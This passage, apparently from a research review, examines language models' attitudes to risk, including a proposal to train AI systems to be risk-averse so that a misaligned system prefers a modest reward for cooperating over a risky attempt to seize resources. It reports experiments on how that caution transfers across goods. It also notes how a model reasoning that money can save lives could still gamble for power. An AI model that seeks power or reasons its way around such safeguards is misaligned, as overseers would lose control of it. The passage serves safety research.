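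Base models also make a poor comparison because their choices are less orderly. Wang and colleagues fitted several kinds of utility function to each model's choices between lotteries. The best-fitting function predicted 70% of the Llama base model's choices and 94% of its tuned version's. For Qwen, the figures were 75% and 83%. Some base models' choices may therefore be little more than noise, and tuning may give these models a consistent attitude to risk rather than make an existing one more cautious.

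### How newer models can be closer to neutral

OpenAI's models moved towards risk neutrality over the five generations that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, and all of them presumably received extensive safety training. Safety training could still make models more cautious, because successive generations differ in many other ways. Ge and colleagues found that training in mathematical reasoning brings models closer to expected value, so the two kinds of training may have opposite effects. If better mathematical training raised a model's risk premium by 20 percentage points and additional safety training lowered it by 10, a premium of −20% would rise to −10%. Without the additional safety training it would have risen to 0%, so that training would have made the new model more cautious than it would otherwise have been.

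A model's attitude to risk may also affect its answers more in some tasks than in others. A model can decide whether to take a coin flip over 20 tokens by calculating the average payoff. In their investment task, Ouyang and colleagues told models to reply with only an amount, and their scale from 0 to 10 gave models nothing to calculate. Safety training might therefore have little effect on a reasoning model's token gambles but still affect its investment advice. Researchers could test this by giving one reasoning model both tasks before and after harmlessness training, with no other change.

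Claude Opus 5's caution in the vignettes and Opus 5.5's refusals might also come from safety training, but Anthropic has not released base versions for comparison.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes deliberately training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, in case their goals turn out to conflict with ours. A sufficiently risk-averse system would choose a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people over a risky attempt to seize far more.

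Thornley and MacAskill recommend a particular kind of caution, called constant absolute risk aversion or CARA. The utility of gaining x dollars is

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

where α measures how cautious the agent is. Dhoot and colleagues use α = 0.01 per dollar. For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the average utility is

0.5 × (−e^(−1)) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.684

and the sure sum with the same utility is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. The agent would accept a sure $40 instead of the flip, but would rather flip than accept $37. Its risk premium is −24%.

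The caution is "absolute" because it depends on the number of dollars at stake. The same agent is almost neutral about small sums and extremely cautious about large ones:

| Coin flip between nothing and | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.88 | −2% |
| $100 | $38 | −24% |
| $1,000 | $69.31 | −86% |
| $1 million | $69.31 | −99.99% |

The flip is never worth more than about $69, however large the prize. An agent with these preferences would therefore take $70 over an even chance of seizing a trillion dollars, whereas a risk-neutral agent would want half a trillion.

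The caution is "constant" because it doesn't depend on wealth. The square-root chooser described at the start became almost risk-neutral once it had $50,000 in the bank, but a CARA agent values the $100 flip at $38 whether it owns nothing or a million dollars. Dhoot and colleagues point out that this makes the behaviour easier to reward accurately, because trainers don't need to know what the model already has or expects to receive.

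The CARA curve implies extreme caution at high stakes. In one test question, a model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and the second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, but the model loses its $70,000 if the gamble fails. Their expected values are $14,280 and $678,800, yet the CARA agent chooses the first because its chance of losing everything is 14% rather than 22%.

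### Training on dollars and testing on lives

Wang and colleagues trained models on choices between money lotteries until their answers matched various utility functions, some cautious and one risk-seeking. They then gave several of the trained versions DOSPERT, a risk questionnaire. The versions' ratings differed most for finance and much less for health and safety, ethics, recreation and social risks. This suggests that the training mainly affected attitudes to money, though these ratings aren't choices between gambles.

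In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to be cautious in gambles with little money at stake, then tested it on gambles with astronomically large stakes. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2% of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70%, direct preference optimisation (which trains a model to prefer one answer to another) to 52%, and activation steering to 39%. The caution therefore extended to enormous sums, but not reliably enough for a safeguard. According to the workshop abstract, it also extended partly to GPU-hours (computing time on the processors that run AI), lives saved and a user's money.

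Dhoot and colleagues repeated three of these training methods on four newer models and reported the results for each good separately. They scored each model by the percentage of its choices that matched the CARA agent's, with one GPU-hour or one life treated like one dollar. The table shows the three models on which worked answers had a clear effect. In the version "with ties", some training questions had two or three equally good options.

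| Model and training | GPU-hours | User's money | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, original | 19 | 23 | 16 |
| Worked answers | 74 | 73 | 52 |
| Worked answers with ties | 83 | 78 | 51 |
| Gemma-4-31B, original | 23 | 21 | 15 |
| Worked answers | 28 | 45 | 25 |
| Worked answers with ties | 54 | 81 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 37 | 45 | 39 |
| Worked answers | 62 | 77 | 49 |
| Worked answers with ties | 47 | 74 | 39 |

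In all six trained versions, the score was lowest for lives. Each figure comes from at most 200 answers, so a difference of less than about 10 points could be chance, but lives scored at least 20 points below a user's money in every version. For Qwen3.8-27B, worked answers didn't raise any of these scores, and direct preference optimisation raised the scores for all three goods by similar amounts.

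The scores for lives may be lower because lives differ from the training questions in both unit and owner, rather than because the model has a special attitude to lives. The training questions were about the model's own dollars. Questions about a user's money change only the owner, and questions about the model's GPU-hours change only the unit. Questions about a user's GPU-hours would help test this explanation, because they would change both, as questions about lives do. If the scores for them were as low as those for lives, there would be no need to suppose that lives were special.

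### Caution as part of a model's character

Dhoot and colleagues' own method gives the model a general description of its character instead of worked gambles. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They put a constitution in the prompt of one copy of the model, then trained the model to answer more like that copy until it could behave that way without the prompt. The training questions were 960 open-ended dilemmas, not menus of gambles like those in the test. The next table gives each original score and the average after training with the twelve constitutions.

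| Model | Own money | Own GPU-hours | User's money | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 → 77 | 19 → 61 | 23 → 46 | 16 → 29 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 → 69 | 23 → 55 | 21 → 25 | 15 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 → 49 | 37 → 49 | 45 → 50 | 39 → 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 → 32 | 29 → 34 | 32 → 29 | 28 → 25 |

The training worked much better on the Gemma models than on the Qwen ones. On both Gemma models, it had a much larger effect on GPU-hours than on lives. But under every constitution, the model was supposed to be cautious only with its own resources and to follow users' preferences when handling theirs. Gemma-4-31B followed this rule almost exactly. It became far more cautious with its own money and GPU-hours, but hardly changed with a user's money or with lives. Because the effect differed between its own money and a user's, the model was probably responding to whose resources were at stake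 rather than to the type of good.

A version of Gemma-4-31B trained to be risk-seeking supports this interpretation. Its score for its own money fell from 14% to 3%, while its score for a user's money rose from 21% to 41%, so it had apparently learned to treat its own resources differently from other people's. Gemma-4-12B distinguished less well between the two. Its caution spread to a user's money, against the constitution's instructions, and to a lesser extent to lives.

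A low score for lives can also result from too much caution. The tests on GPU-hours, lives and a user's money include some options that are too risky and others that only an overcautious agent would choose, so a model that became far more cautious than the CARA agent would score badly. Gemma-4-31B did become somewhat overcautious with its own money. Its score on a separate set of favourable gambles fell from 82% to an average of 70%.

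Training models to be cautious also appeared to make them less patient. All four became more inclined to choose a smaller, earlier reward over a larger, later one. Their attitude to delay may not have changed, though, because a CARA agent gets little extra utility from the larger reward. An agent with linear utility and a 5% discount rate would wait up to 14 years to receive $200 instead of $100 now. An agent with the CARA curve and the same discount rate would wait only about six years.

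### Whether caution about lives is wanted

This training is meant to stop an AI system from gambling for power, so weak transfer to lives may be a good result. The CARA curve makes sense for a system's own money, since it does little harm if the system has no interest in a second million dollars. Applied to lives with α = 0.01 per life, the curve leads to terrible choices. In the Asian disease problem, a CARA agent would consider the gamble only as good as saving 40 people for certain, about a fifth of its expected value. It would also rather save 500 people for certain than take a 99% chance of saving a million.

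A milder curve would give less extreme answers, but each extra life saved would still count for less than the last. An AI system advising a health ministry should follow the ministry's policy on risk, just as, under the constitution, it should follow a user's preferences about the user's money.

Caution about money is hard to keep separate from risk neutrality about lives, because money can save lives. Suppose a model is risk-neutral about lives and believes it can save one person for every $5,000 it spends. A coin flip for $1 billion would then save 100,000 lives on average, so the model has a strong reason to choose it over a sure $70. Caution about money therefore works as a safeguard only if the model doesn't want the money for some other goal about which it is risk-neutral. A designer could try to make the model cautious about everything it wants, but the model would then make bad decisions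 about lives. The designer could instead teach it to keep its own resources separate from its concern for other people, but that separation might be unstable in a model that reasons carefully about what money can buy.

### What a test with both money and lives would show

Training models to be cautious about dollars shows how far that caution spreads, but ordinary safety training teaches something else, with examples more likely to involve harm to people than coin flips. Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that the effects of safety training can spread from moral questions to money. The effect on choices about lives could be even larger. No published study seems to have given base and safety-trained versions of a model the same gambles in dollars and in lives, so the claim that safety training makes models especially careful about lives is untested.

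The original Gemma and Qwen models offer weak evidence, because their developers had already trained them as chat models. Their scores were similar for lives (15% to 39%) and GPU-hours (19% to 37%), so there is no clear sign that they were more cautious about lives. Without scores for their base versions, we can't tell how safety training changed their attitude to risk in either case.

The three views make different predictions about such a study. Suppose a base model has a risk premium of −5% for both dollars and lives:

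- If models apply one rule to every good, safety training should change both premiums by the same amount, perhaps to −15%. A model that calculates expected value would move towards zero for both.
- If the type of good matters, the premiums could separate, for example to −10% for dollars and −30% for lives. The claim about special care for lives predicts a gap in this direction, and the gap should remain when the stakes and the beneficiary are the same.
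- If the answers mostly reflect the question, any gap should change with the wording, or disappear once the prompt states everyone's fate.

Safety training, if it has any effect, could make models either more or less willing to take risks with lives. A model trained to avoid causing harm might refuse to gamble with people's lives. It might also refuse to choose a program under which 400 people will certainly die, and so take the gamble instead. Researchers would need to test both gain wording (lives saved) and loss wording (deaths) before describing the trained model as more cautious.

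The Olmo models would suit this test because checkpoints are available from successive stages of their training, including the versions that Ge and colleagues used. Researchers could give each checkpoint a price list for dollars and another for lives, and look for the stage at which the two certainty equivalents start to differ. They would also have to record refusals, since safety training may make a model less willing to answer questions about lives.
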